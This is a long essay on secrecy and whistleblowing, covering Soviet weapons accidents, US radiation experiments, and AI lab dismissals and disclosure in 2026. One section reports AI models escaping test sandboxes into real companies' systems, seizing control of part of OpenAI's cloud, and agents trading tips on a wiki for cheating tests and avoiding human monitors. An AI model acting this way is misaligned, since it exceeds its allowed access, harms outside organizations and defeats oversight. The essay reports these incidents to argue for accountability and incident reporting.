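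A resignation can do more when the employee is free to explain it. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for people to control. He was due to testify to the New York City Council on October 5, at the same hearing as representatives of large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that lawmakers in Washington had called for new rules after an Anthropic researcher spoke out. However, employees who resign lose access to the lab's later work.

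### Vil Mirzayanov and the Novichok agents

The chemist Vil Mirzayanov worked for 26 years at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet chemical weapons. Part of his job was to make sure foreign spies could not detect its work, so he measured what escaped into the air and water outside. He found traces of toxic chemicals there, which worried him.

In October 1991 he published an article about the program in a Moscow newspaper. It attracted little attention, and he soon lost his job. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, published a second article in *Moscow News*. They disclosed that the institute had developed a new class of nerve agents, now known as Novichok, and had continued this work while the government was negotiating a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. They did not publish the formulas.

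Security agents arrested Mirzayanov that October and held him for 11 days. Prosecutors charged him with revealing state secrets under rules that were secret. When the closed trial began in January 1994, he refused to take part and went back to jail for several weeks. Scientists and politicians abroad protested. Another chemist from the program, Vladimir Uglev, threatened to publish the formulas if the prosecution continued. In March the prosecutors dropped the case, concluding that the evidence did not establish a crime.

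Mirzayanov's complaint was partly about legality, but it would have been hard to name a law that Russia had broken, because the Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet open for signature. He mainly accused the government of deceiving the countries it was negotiating with. Nobody with the power to inspect the institute followed up on his public warning, and it had little effect on the treaty, which did not list any Novichok agents until 2020, two years after Russian agents used one in Salisbury, England. By then, governments had known of the program for a quarter of a century.

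### Protected disclosure in classified work

US law now gives people in secret programs a safer way to raise concerns than going to a newspaper. Under a 1998 law, an employee or contractor of an intelligence agency can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may contact the committees directly, after giving notice and following instructions for protecting the secrets.

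An urgent concern can be a violation of law, a serious abuse, or a serious problem in how an agency runs or funds an intelligence activity. The law excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters", so it probably would not have covered the objections of Franck, Szilard and Rotblat. The broader law for most other federal employees also covers a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It might have covered someone who expected Trinity's fallout to land on ranches.

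The 1998 law created a channel for whistleblowers but did not forbid retaliation against people who used it. President Obama banned such retaliation in a 2012 directive, including by revoking a security clearance, which can end a career in classified work. Congress put similar protections into law in 2014 and extended them to contractors in 2018.

It is doubtful how well whistleblower protections work. In 2018 the Daily Beast reported on an unpublished government review of 190 retaliation complaints at six agencies. The agencies had sided with the whistleblower in only one case, after 742 days. Some of the other complaints were surely unfounded, but a success rate of about half a percent gives employees little reason to trust the system.

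Officials can also withhold complaints from Congress. In August 2019 an intelligence employee complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general judged the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it after Justice Department lawyers advised that the whistleblower law did not cover it. Congress received the complaint weeks later, after its existence became public. Trump fired the inspector general the following April.

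### What AI employees may say

Contracts, rather than classification, restrict what a private lab's employees can say. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists exposed it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* covers the fallout and the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had fired that April over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

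In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for better protection for whistleblowers, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. The next month, news emerged that anonymous whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and five senators demanded information about the company's safety work, as *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers From OpenAI* recounts. The SEC forbids companies to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. That rule can apply to any private company with investors, including SSI, but an unsafe experiment is not usually a securities violation.

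Since 2016, trade secret law has allowed employees to reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. The exception doesn't cover disclosures to outside evaluators.

California's SB 53 goes further. Since January 2026 it has protected employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only at companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Only companies above the revenue threshold for risk summaries must offer an anonymous internal channel, so SSI would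 not have to provide one.

### The OpenAI dismissals

On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

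OpenAI was looking for a leak after The Information reported in September that its new Astra model used a design that made its reasoning harder for people to follow. According to the *Journal*'s later account, summarized in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI's security team called three safety researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on the messaging app Signal. The team suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, partly through disappearing messages.

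Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on October 8 in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied being the source for The Information's article and said it had undermined their efforts to get several companies to limit such designs. They also denied going beyond their jobs by talking to outsiders, and said that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while they were working on it.

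Their accounts of the individual dismissals differ. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on keeping models easy to monitor, and said he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang said she was dismissed over her access to an executive's email. She said she had been given the access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident.

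OpenAI denied that it was punishing dissent, saying in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

Outsiders can't tell which side is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the disappearing messages might have been a way to hide a leak or just a privacy habit. Both sides could be partly right if the researchers broke a rule that the company had not previously enforced. Such inconsistent enforcement would still be a bad way to run a safety team, because people who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will probably tell the evaluator less. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police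 themselves* that the firings expose the risks of self-policing. The firings are at least good evidence of one risk, that the company writes the rules, investigates the breach and decides the punishment.

An earlier warning at OpenAI is more revealing about safety. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter about the dismissals that twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, sent Altman on October 29. Citing *The New York Times*, they wrote that two employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. OpenAI has since said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. So the two employees had apparently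 found a real, fixable problem and reported it to the right people in time.

Casar and his colleagues asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and asked for answers to 11 sets of questions by November 13. OpenAI kept working with METR and named it as an embedded assessor that month, so one of the researchers' fears did not come true. But Apollo must tell OpenAI before talking with unapproved employees, and that rule won't reassure people who watched the firings.

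### Dissent in a lab of fifty

SSI's employees probably see a larger share of their company's work than OpenAI's do, because there is less of it. A researcher at SSI would be more likely to notice that a test had gone badly and that nobody had followed it up. SSI also has no product to ship, so its managers would lack the excuse that OpenAI's executives reportedly gave, though pressure from impatient investors could give them another.

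Speaking up anonymously would be much harder at a lab as small as SSI. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. SSI's entire staff is less than a seventh of that number. If a regulator asked SSI about an experiment that only five people had seen, managers could guess who had talked without checking anyone's phone.

The money would also be a strong reason to keep quiet. Nobody outside SSI knows how its shares are divided, but at its April 2025 valuation even a tenth of one percent would be worth a lot on paper:

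0.1% × $32 billion = $32 million

Shares in a private company are hard to sell without its cooperation, so an employee who left SSI on bad terms might still depend on it for years.

Belief in a lab's mission could discourage objections or prompt them. People who join a company because they trust its founder to build superintelligence safely may be slow to conclude that he isn't doing so. But Rotblat left because he had believed in the original purpose and saw that it no longer applied, and the three OpenAI researchers wrote that the company's mission had been central to their lives. Workload may matter as much as belief. The Chicago scientists organized after their main work was done, while those at Los Alamos, who were racing to finish the bomb, produced no comparable petition. A lab close to superintelligence would be more like Los Alamos than Chicago.

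SSI could make objections easier by naming someone outside the company, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, whom any employee could contact without telling management. Its contracts would have to exempt those conversations from confidentiality and guarantee that nobody could lose equity over them. The exemption should cover serious disagreement about risk as well as lawbreaking, since few, if any, laws yet govern how to build a superintelligence. The exemption could still exclude details of training methods that the outside contact didn't need.

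The recipient should also review any dismissal of a safety researcher before it takes effect, with access to the company's evidence. If there were a real leak, SSI could suspend the researcher's computer access during the review. The recipient would need the right to take an unanswered warning to a government agency, because Franck's report got no further than Stimson's office even though he had been promised that a senior official would hear him.

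## Accidents hidden by secrecy: Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk

People in the Soviet weapons programs had even fewer places to take a complaint than Szilard or Franck did. The ministries that ran the secret plants usually investigated their own accidents, and the leaders above them also wanted the accidents kept secret. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals, and in 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million people in the same region. Moscow acknowledged the explosion after 32 years and the anthrax leak after 13.

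### The explosion at Mayak

Mayak made plutonium for Soviet bombs. Its workers lived in a closed city that appeared on no public map, so the accident was named after Kyshtym, the nearest town on the map.

Extracting plutonium from reactor fuel leaves liquid waste that its own radioactivity keeps hot for years. Mayak stored this waste in water-cooled underground steel tanks. One tank's cooling failed, and so did the instruments that should have warned the staff. The water in the waste slowly evaporated, leaving 70 to 80 tons of dry salts, mainly sodium nitrate and acetates. Acetates can burn, and nitrate supplies the oxygen, as it does in gunpowder. On the afternoon of September 29, 1957, the mixture reached about 350°C and exploded with the force of perhaps 70 to 100 tons of TNT.

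About 90% of the radioactivity fell close to the tank. The wind carried the rest northeast for nearly 200 miles, over land where about 270,000 people lived. The most lasting danger was strontium-90, which collects in bone much as calcium does.

The authorities evacuated people in stages:

| Time after the explosion | People moved |
|---|---|
| 7–10 days | About 1,150 |
| 8 months | About 2,280 |
| 11 months | About 4,200 |
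| 22 months | About 3,100 |

By later Soviet estimates, even the villagers evacuated first received an average dose of about 50 rem, ten times what the US Department of Energy now allows its workers in a year. Soldiers moved them without telling them what had happened. A week after the explosion, a Chelyabinsk newspaper attributed the strange glow in the sky to the northern lights. People farther away kept eating local food for months. Nobody knows how many people died, and there is little documentary support for the figure of 200 or more that appears in many lists of nuclear accidents.

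Efim Slavsky, the minister in charge of Mayak, had taken office two months before the explosion and had once run the plant. He remained minister until 1986. He was as well placed as anyone to demand an explanation for the cooling failure, but he had little reason to make it public.

### Medvedev's disclosure

The biologist Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet exile in London, made the explosion widely known in November 1976 when he mentioned it in passing in *New Scientist*. He had assumed that Western experts already knew about it. John Hill, the chairman of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, called the story rubbish. A month later Lev Tumerman, a scientist who had emigrated to Israel, wrote that he had driven through the area in 1960 and seen road signs telling drivers to keep their windows shut and not to stop for the next 30 kilometers.

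Medvedev then looked for evidence in ordinary Soviet science journals. Biologists had published many papers on how strontium-90 moved through lakes, plants and animals, but the papers didn't explain how it had got there because censors had removed any mention of the accident. The remaining details were still enough to locate it. The lakes were far too big to have been contaminated deliberately for an experiment, the species pointed to the Urals, and the dates pointed to 1957 or 1958.

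American scientists still disagreed about what had happened. A team at Oak Ridge supported Medvedev and noticed that some 30 small communities had disappeared from Soviet maps. In 1982 two Los Alamos analysts argued that years of careless waste disposal could explain the contamination better than a large explosion. They were partly right about the carelessness, since Mayak had poured waste into a nearby river. But in June 1989 Soviet deputy minister Boris Nikipelov confirmed the explosion.

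### What the CIA knew

The CIA had known since about 1959 that something serious had happened near Kyshtym. In 1977 it released some of its files after freedom-of-information requests. The files contained informants' accounts of an explosion, evacuations and closed food shops, but these disagreed about the date and cause.

Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, suspected that the CIA had kept quiet to protect the young American nuclear industry. The best argument for this is that the agency passed up an obvious propaganda victory at the height of the Cold War. But no released file is known to contain an order to keep quiet for that reason, and there are more ordinary explanations. Publishing the reports could have exposed informants, and Moscow could easily have denied a vague accusation. Intelligence agencies also keep most of what they learn secret by default. Routine secrecy is probably enough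 to explain the silence, though concern for the industry may have made officials more comfortable with it.

### The anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk

In early April 1979, people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk began to die of what looked like pneumonia. On April 10 a pathologist, Faina Abramova, performed an autopsy that suggested anthrax, and laboratory tests soon confirmed it. Health officials then quickly handed out antibiotics, hosed down buildings, and offered vaccination to about 59,000 people, most of whom accepted.

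Officials also told residents that the source of the outbreak was meat from infected animals. They seized uninspected meat, and leaflets warned people not to buy meat from private sellers. Nobody told the public about Compound 19, a military laboratory upwind of the victims. The KGB confiscated hospital records, but Abramova and her colleague Lev Grinberg hid some of their notes and tissue samples.

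The United States asked about the outbreak in March 1980. The question was awkward because the Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning biological weapons, which took effect in 1975. Moscow again blamed tainted meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors gave American scientists the same explanation, with autopsy slides and a detailed account of contaminated animal feed. One of the doctors, Pyotr Burgasov, had helped manage the response in 1979 and had earlier worked in the military's germ weapons program.

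Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government on biological weapons, was among the Western scientists who found the story plausible. Anthrax was common among livestock in the region, and people can catch it from infected meat. New cases had also kept appearing for about six weeks, which didn't seem to fit a single leak, because most experts expected people who had inhaled spores to fall ill within days.

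Some scientists had another reason to doubt the accusation about Sverdlovsk. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration had accused the Soviet Union of supplying a toxic weapon called yellow rain in Southeast Asia, but Meselson and others showed that samples of it were largely bee droppings. It was reasonable to be wary after that, although the Sverdlovsk accusation was correct.

### How Meselson's team found the source

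In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, said the military had caused it but gave few details. Meselson took a team to the city that June, and its members went back the following year. They published their findings in *Science* in 1994 as *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*.

The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin led the interviews with survivors and victims' families. The team began with an official list of 68 people who had died, which the KGB had compiled so the government could compensate their families. They compared the list with gravestones, hospital records and the pathologists' notes, and gathered information on 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

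The team learned the most by asking where each person had been during the day. Home addresses alone gave a scattered picture, because many people worked across town. The researchers knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, and 57 of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city, about two and a half miles away. Sales of contaminated meat would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

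Several patients were military reservists who had entered the strip only to attend classes that began on Monday, April 2. Airport weather records showed a steady wind from the north that day, parallel to the strip, and hardly any such wind on the days that followed. Farther south on the same line, sheep and cows had died of anthrax in six villages, the most distant about 30 miles from the compound. Each piece of evidence could be explained another way, but together they left little doubt that the spores came from Compound 19 that Monday.

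The autopsy findings were consistent with the map. In 1993 Abramova, Grinberg and two colleagues reported that the chests of 42 victims showed the damage typical of inhaled anthrax. Cases appeared over six weeks, which is compatible with a single release because spores can stay dormant in the lungs for weeks.

The team could not find out what the laboratory had been doing that day or how the spores got out. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet program who later defected, wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it. He had heard this from others, and he placed the accident on the previous Friday. Meselson's team estimated the release at between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, while other analysts think it was much larger. No one could explain why no known patient was under 24. The Russian military has never released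 its records of the accident.

### Later genetic evidence

The hidden tissue samples allowed geneticists to study the bacteria decades later. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue* placed the main strain in a large family found across Europe and Asia. This result is consistent with reports that the laboratory was growing Anthrax 836, a strain that Soviet scientists isolated from a rodent in Kirov in the 1950s.

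In *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (2016), Sahl, Pearson and colleagues reconstructed most of the anthrax strain's genome from two victims' tissue. They found that the strain was closely related to a Russian vaccine strain and showed no sign of genetic engineering or added drug resistance.

Genetics alone would not have settled the argument, because one would expect an ordinary Russian strain both in infected cattle and in a weapons plant that had grown a natural strain in bulk. The genome mainly shows how far the Soviet scientists had altered the bacteria, and they apparently had not altered this strain.

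### What the silence cost

The clearest harm from secrecy was late treatment. Patients in Sverdlovsk most often fell ill nine or ten days after exposure, and antibiotics work much better before symptoms begin. If the laboratory's commanders knew about the leak on April 2, a warning that day could have saved many of those who died. Whether they knew is uncertain, though Alibek's account implies that somebody discovered the missing filter within hours. After the diagnosis, secrecy probably did less medical harm, because the antibiotics and vaccine were appropriate whatever the source. Along the Kyshtym trace, people who had not been told their food was contaminated could not avoid it.

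Silence about the Kyshtym explosion also kept other plants from learning from it. At Hanford, the United States stored similar waste in underground tanks, some of which held nitrates mixed with ferrocyanide, another combination that can explode if it gets hot and dry enough. In 1990, the year after the Soviet admission, Congress ordered the Department of Energy to identify Hanford's dangerous tanks, and the new nuclear safety board pressed it to monitor them better. Researchers later found that most of the ferrocyanide had broken down, so Hanford may never have been close to an explosion, but nobody knew that in the three decades before 1990. The CIA could not have explained the chemistry to Hanford's engineers in 1959, but even a rumor about an exploding waste tank would have been a good reason to check the temperatures in their own.

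Soviet specialists did learn from Kyshtym. They set up a research station on the contaminated land, worked out how to farm some of it again, and used this experience after the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986. People in a secret program can therefore learn from its accidents, as long as those who need the information have clearance to receive it.

Outsiders misjudged both programs. Hill thought the Kyshtym explosion was imaginary, and Meselson was willing to believe an innocent explanation for Sverdlovsk. Other outsiders overstated the harm, and some early Western reports put the anthrax deaths at a thousand or more. The most serious error was about the germ weapons program, which was enormous and illegal and kept growing through the 1980s while scientists argued about whether contaminated meat had caused the outbreak.

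### Secrecy or Soviet rule?

Dictatorship explains only part of this secrecy. The Soviet Union had no free press, independent courts or opposition politicians, and the KGB could take a hospital's files. But the US Army also said nothing to the ranchers under Trinity's fallout, and the American public waited about four decades to learn of Hanford's early iodine releases, longer than Soviet citizens waited for the truth about Kyshtym.

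An accident in Utah is a closer comparison with Sverdlovsk. In March 1968 the Army tested the nerve agent VX from a jet at Dugway Proving Ground, and thousands of sheep in a nearby valley fell ill or died. The Army at first denied responsibility, but about a week later Senator Frank Moss released a Pentagon document that confirmed the test. The Army paid the main rancher without accepting blame. An internal report that called the evidence of nerve agent incontrovertible became public only in 1998, 30 years after the accident, so the Army took longer to disclose the truth than Yeltsin did. But Americans didn't have to wait for the Army to admit it, because ranchers could show reporters their dead sheep and a senator could force the release of a document.

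Britain was only partly open about a fire at its Windscale plutonium plant, which broke out 11 days after the Kyshtym explosion. The government stopped sales of local milk within days, but Prime Minister Harold Macmillan suppressed the full inquiry report, which came out in 1988.

These cases suggest that even in a democracy, secrecy is enough to make officials respond to harm at first with a false explanation or none. Political freedom mostly affects how long this lasts, and it helps much less when people can't see the harm. Dead sheep in Utah caused a scandal almost at once, while invisible iodine at Hanford did not. This suggests that Soviet political control mattered more at Sverdlovsk, where dozens of people died in a large city, than at Kyshtym, because an American plant might also have kept a similar secret for years.

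### The AI incidents of 2026

AI accidents, like radiation, are often invisible. In 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had entered real organizations' computer systems during tests. Most of the tests asked a model to break into a fictional company, to measure its hacking skills before release. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet.

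| Company | What happened | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models entered Hugging Face's systems in July | Hugging Face reported an intrusion, then OpenAI identified its models |
| Anthropic | Four incidents, the earliest in January | The company searched its own records |
| Meta | A model entered another company's systems | The company announced it in August |
| Google | Three incidents in May | *The Wall Street Journal* reported them in September |

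Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it but not which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On July 21, OpenAI said the model was one of its own. Two days later, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents and found three. It reached two of the three affected organizations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

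The search had missed a fourth incident. Anthropic found it in August while assembling records for METR's upcoming independent investigation, so the investigation improved the evidence before it had properly begun. Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had been told that they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models had discounted strong evidence that they were not in one, and it called their behavior misaligned. The July account was honest, but it would have given readers too favorable a view of the models.

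Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta blamed a testing partner's error for giving its model internet access. The testing company Irregular, which had also run the Anthropic tests, said it notified the relevant labs in late July, but Google confirmed its incidents only on September 18, after the *Journal*'s article. Irregular told Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that the same security problems had led to the incidents at other labs. If somebody had noticed Anthropic's January incident at the time and warned the others, Google's three in May might not have happened. Ignorance, rather than secrecy, prevented that warning. OpenAI's disclosure in July gave Anthropic a reason to look for problems, which Hanford did not get from any Soviet announcement.

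OpenAI was less forthcoming about another incident. For roughly two months, its agents had used a nearly abandoned German wiki to exchange tips on cheating in tests and avoiding human monitors. Independent researchers found more than 15,000 of their edits. The activity stopped soon after someone visited the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI, which suggests that employees knew. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). Unnamed employees said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and said the industry lacked a standard for reporting such events.

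US senator Blumenthal (2026) then asked OpenAI to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment. He quoted an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company. One anonymous remark is hard to judge, but it fits what OpenAI later had to concede about earlier warning signs.

### The same accidents at a closed lab

Outsiders would probably not have heard about most of these incidents if they had happened at a closed lab. A victim might notice a break-in, as Hugging Face did, but would have trouble tracing the attack to a model that nobody outside the lab had used. Irregular knew about the incidents at several labs, but SSI is not publicly known to use an outside testing company. Reporters would have to find a source among about fifty employees.

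That leaves the lab itself, which would have to search its records and volunteer what it found. Anthropic did this just after OpenAI had shown that a lab could survive disclosure. But Anthropic also sells products to businesses that want to trust it, while SSI has no customers to reassure. A closed lab that ran fewer hacking tests might have fewer such accidents, but it would also know less about what its models could do.

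An accident that stayed on the lab's own computers would be even easier to hide. During the Hugging Face episode, OpenAI's agents also broke into some of OpenAI's internal systems and gained high-level control over part of its cloud computing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The public learned about this from OpenAI's technical report on the attack, and there might have been no report if the attack hadn't had an outside victim. Yet for a lab trying to build superintelligence, a model taking over the computers it runs on could be the most important kind of accident.

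Current law would not reliably require disclosure of incidents like these. Nolan found no US law that required OpenAI to disclose them. California's incident rules, for instance, cover loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. The EU requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the most serious, but this generally applies only to companies that have put a model on the European market. Ordinary data breach laws mostly require the organization that lost the data to report the breach, and it can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

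Any duty to report serious incidents to an outside body should therefore cover every escape from a test environment, even if the model never left the company's own network. Reports should be due within a few days, so that the body can warn other labs about the weakness without revealing which lab found it or how its models work. The body should also be able to inspect a lab's logs, because Anthropic missed an incident in its first search even though it was trying to find them all.

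## Accountability after the fact: the American human radiation experiments

Retrospective accountability means investigating secret work after it ends, disclosing what happened, and compensating the people harmed. It requires surviving records, an authority able to open them, and someone left to compensate. Meselson's team never got the military's records on Sverdlovsk. American investigators had a much better chance of getting records in 1994, when President Clinton ordered federal agencies to open their files on radiation experiments dating back to the Manhattan Project.

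### The plutonium injections

In 1945 the Manhattan Project's doctors could measure the plutonium in a worker's urine, but they couldn't tell from that how much was still in the body. To find out, they injected hospital patients with known amounts of plutonium and measured how much they excreted. According to the Nuclear Museum, they did this at hospitals in Oak Ridge, Rochester, Chicago and San Francisco. They injected 18 people between April 1945 and July 1947.

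The doctors did not expect the plutonium to help these patients. They mostly chose people who seemed unlikely to live another ten years, so that the plutonium would not have time to cause cancer. But seven of the 18 lived more than ten years and five lived more than twenty (House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power, *Markey Releases Report on Three Decades of Radiation Experiments on U.S. Citizens*, 1986). One of them, a California house painter named Albert Stevens, had an ulcer that his doctors had mistaken for stomach cancer.

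Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments later tried to establish what the patients knew, and published its conclusions in the *ACHRE Report* in 1995. At Oak Ridge, a doctor who said he had injected Ebb Cade, a construction worker, reported that nobody had obtained Cade's consent. The patients in Rochester apparently knew nothing about the experiment. A Chicago investigator recalled telling patients that the injection "was not necessarily for the benefit of the patients but might help other people". This was misleading because there was no prospect of benefit to the patients, but most of the others were told less.

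The committee called the plutonium injections unethical, though it could not determine whether they had physically harmed anyone. One of its 14 members disagreed with the majority's reading of the evidence. The results of the research still help protect nuclear workers. But the doctors could probably have found volunteers, because people later wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission offering to be subjects in radiation research.

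### The 1947 memoranda

In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, one of the doctors who had set the evacuation threshold for Trinity, recommended declassifying a report on two of the Chicago patients because he saw nothing in it that the secrecy rules protected. The AEC took over from the Army a few weeks later and disagreed. One of its declassification officers warned in February 1947 that the experiments could lead to "a devastating lawsuit", according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. In March the AEC restricted the report again.

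On April 17, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC turned this into a general instruction. He wanted to withhold any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits" (The Harvard Crimson, *Official Denied Existence of Govt Radiation*). Such documents were to be classified secret, according to Deseret News' *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994). Groves, fearing lawsuits, had at least put radiation monitors on the roads around Trinity. By 1947 the injections were nearly finished, so acting on the same fear could do little except keep the patients from finding out.

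That same month, the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, set rules for future experiments. A treatment had to offer some hope of helping the patient, and two doctors had to certify in writing that the patient understood and agreed. In November he asked for the patient's own informed consent in writing. The AEC also used these standards to decide which older experiments it could declassify. The plutonium injections had shown the need for these rules, but seventeen of them had broken both, so the new standards became another reason they had to stay secret.

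Elmer Allen, the last patient injected, received plutonium in July 1947, after the first of Wilson's letters. Two doctors attested that he had agreed to an experimental procedure, which looked like compliance, but he probably did not know that the plutonium had no prospect of helping him.

The AEC's scientists compiled the results in a 1950 report that became the basis for plutonium safety procedures, but the public could not get it until 1971. In 1973, researchers at Argonne National Laboratory knew of four surviving patients. They examined one survivor and exhumed another patient's body. AEC officials falsely told relatives and Allen's doctor that this follow-up concerned past medical treatment. According to the House subcommittee, the survivors did not learn about the plutonium until 1974.

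### A top secret rule on consent

The Defense Department went further than the AEC on paper. In February 1953, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson signed *Use of Human Volunteers in Experimental Research*, usually called the Wilson memorandum. It adopted most of the Nuremberg Code, the principles for human experiments that American judges had set out in 1947 when they convicted Nazi doctors. For research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare, every subject had to give voluntary, informed consent in writing before a witness. The secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force also had to approve each experiment.

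But the memorandum was top secret. It went to the three service secretaries, with copies to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a research board. The day after Wilson signed it, an administrator at that board asked to copy it for five committees that dealt with human experiments. Wilson's office refused, according to the Department of Defense's *Report on Search for Human Radiation Experiment Records* (1997). The department explains that it normally classified memoranda on weapons of mass destruction as top secret. Nothing in the text describes a weapon, though, and the secrecy made it hard for soldiers without clearance to invoke the rights it gave them.

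Compliance was uneven. The Army sent the policy to some of its researchers within three months, but it treated the rules as optional for outside contractors. The Pentagon's searchers found no evidence that the Navy, which already had its own rule that research subjects be volunteers, had sent the policy below the secretary's office, or that the Air Force had sent it beyond a few senior offices.

Even the Army could avoid the rules by calling an experiment something else. In 1953 it tested ways of decontaminating troops exposed to mustard gas, nerve gas and biological agents in an operation called Top Hat. The troops had neither volunteered nor been informed. The Army labeled the operation a "local field exercise" and did not submit it for the secretary's approval, according to the National Academies' *Veterans at Risk* (1993). The Pentagon declassified the Wilson memorandum in August 1975,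 more than 22 years after Wilson signed it.

### From Markey to O'Leary

Congress published many of the facts seven years before they caused a scandal. In October 1986 Representative Edward Markey, who chaired the House energy subcommittee, released a staff report on 31 experiments involving about 695 people. The report drew on the Department of Energy's own documents and described the plutonium injections. Markey asked the department to find the subjects, study their health and compensate them.

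The findings drew little attention. According to IPPNW (2023), an antinuclear federation of physicians, Markey and other critics thought they were ignored partly because they threatened President Reagan's nuclear buildup. That may have mattered to the administration, but it doesn't explain why newspapers showed so little interest. A simpler explanation is that the plutonium patients were still anonymous.

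Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, supplied the names. She had spent years tracing patients whom government documents identified only by codes. One document mentioned a doctor in Italy, Texas, so she called the city hall there and soon spoke to the widow of one of the patients, Elmer Allen. The *Tribune* published her series in November 1993.

Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary was already preparing to release a large amount of secret information about the nuclear weapons program when an aide told her about Welsome's coming series. She added the human experiments to the list and acknowledged them at a press conference on December 7, along with nuclear tests that the government had never announced. Welsome had made the patients real to readers, but O'Leary had the authority Welsome lacked to order the files opened, because she ran the department that had inherited the AEC's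 records.

### The advisory committee

On January 15, 1994, Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, chaired by the bioethicist Ruth Faden. Thirteen of its 14 members were experts in fields like medicine, ethics, history and law, and one represented the public. Clinton told every agency involved to give the committee whatever it needed, including documents that were still secret. The committee's *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* describes 16 public meetings, more than 200 witnesses and hundreds of thousands of documents.

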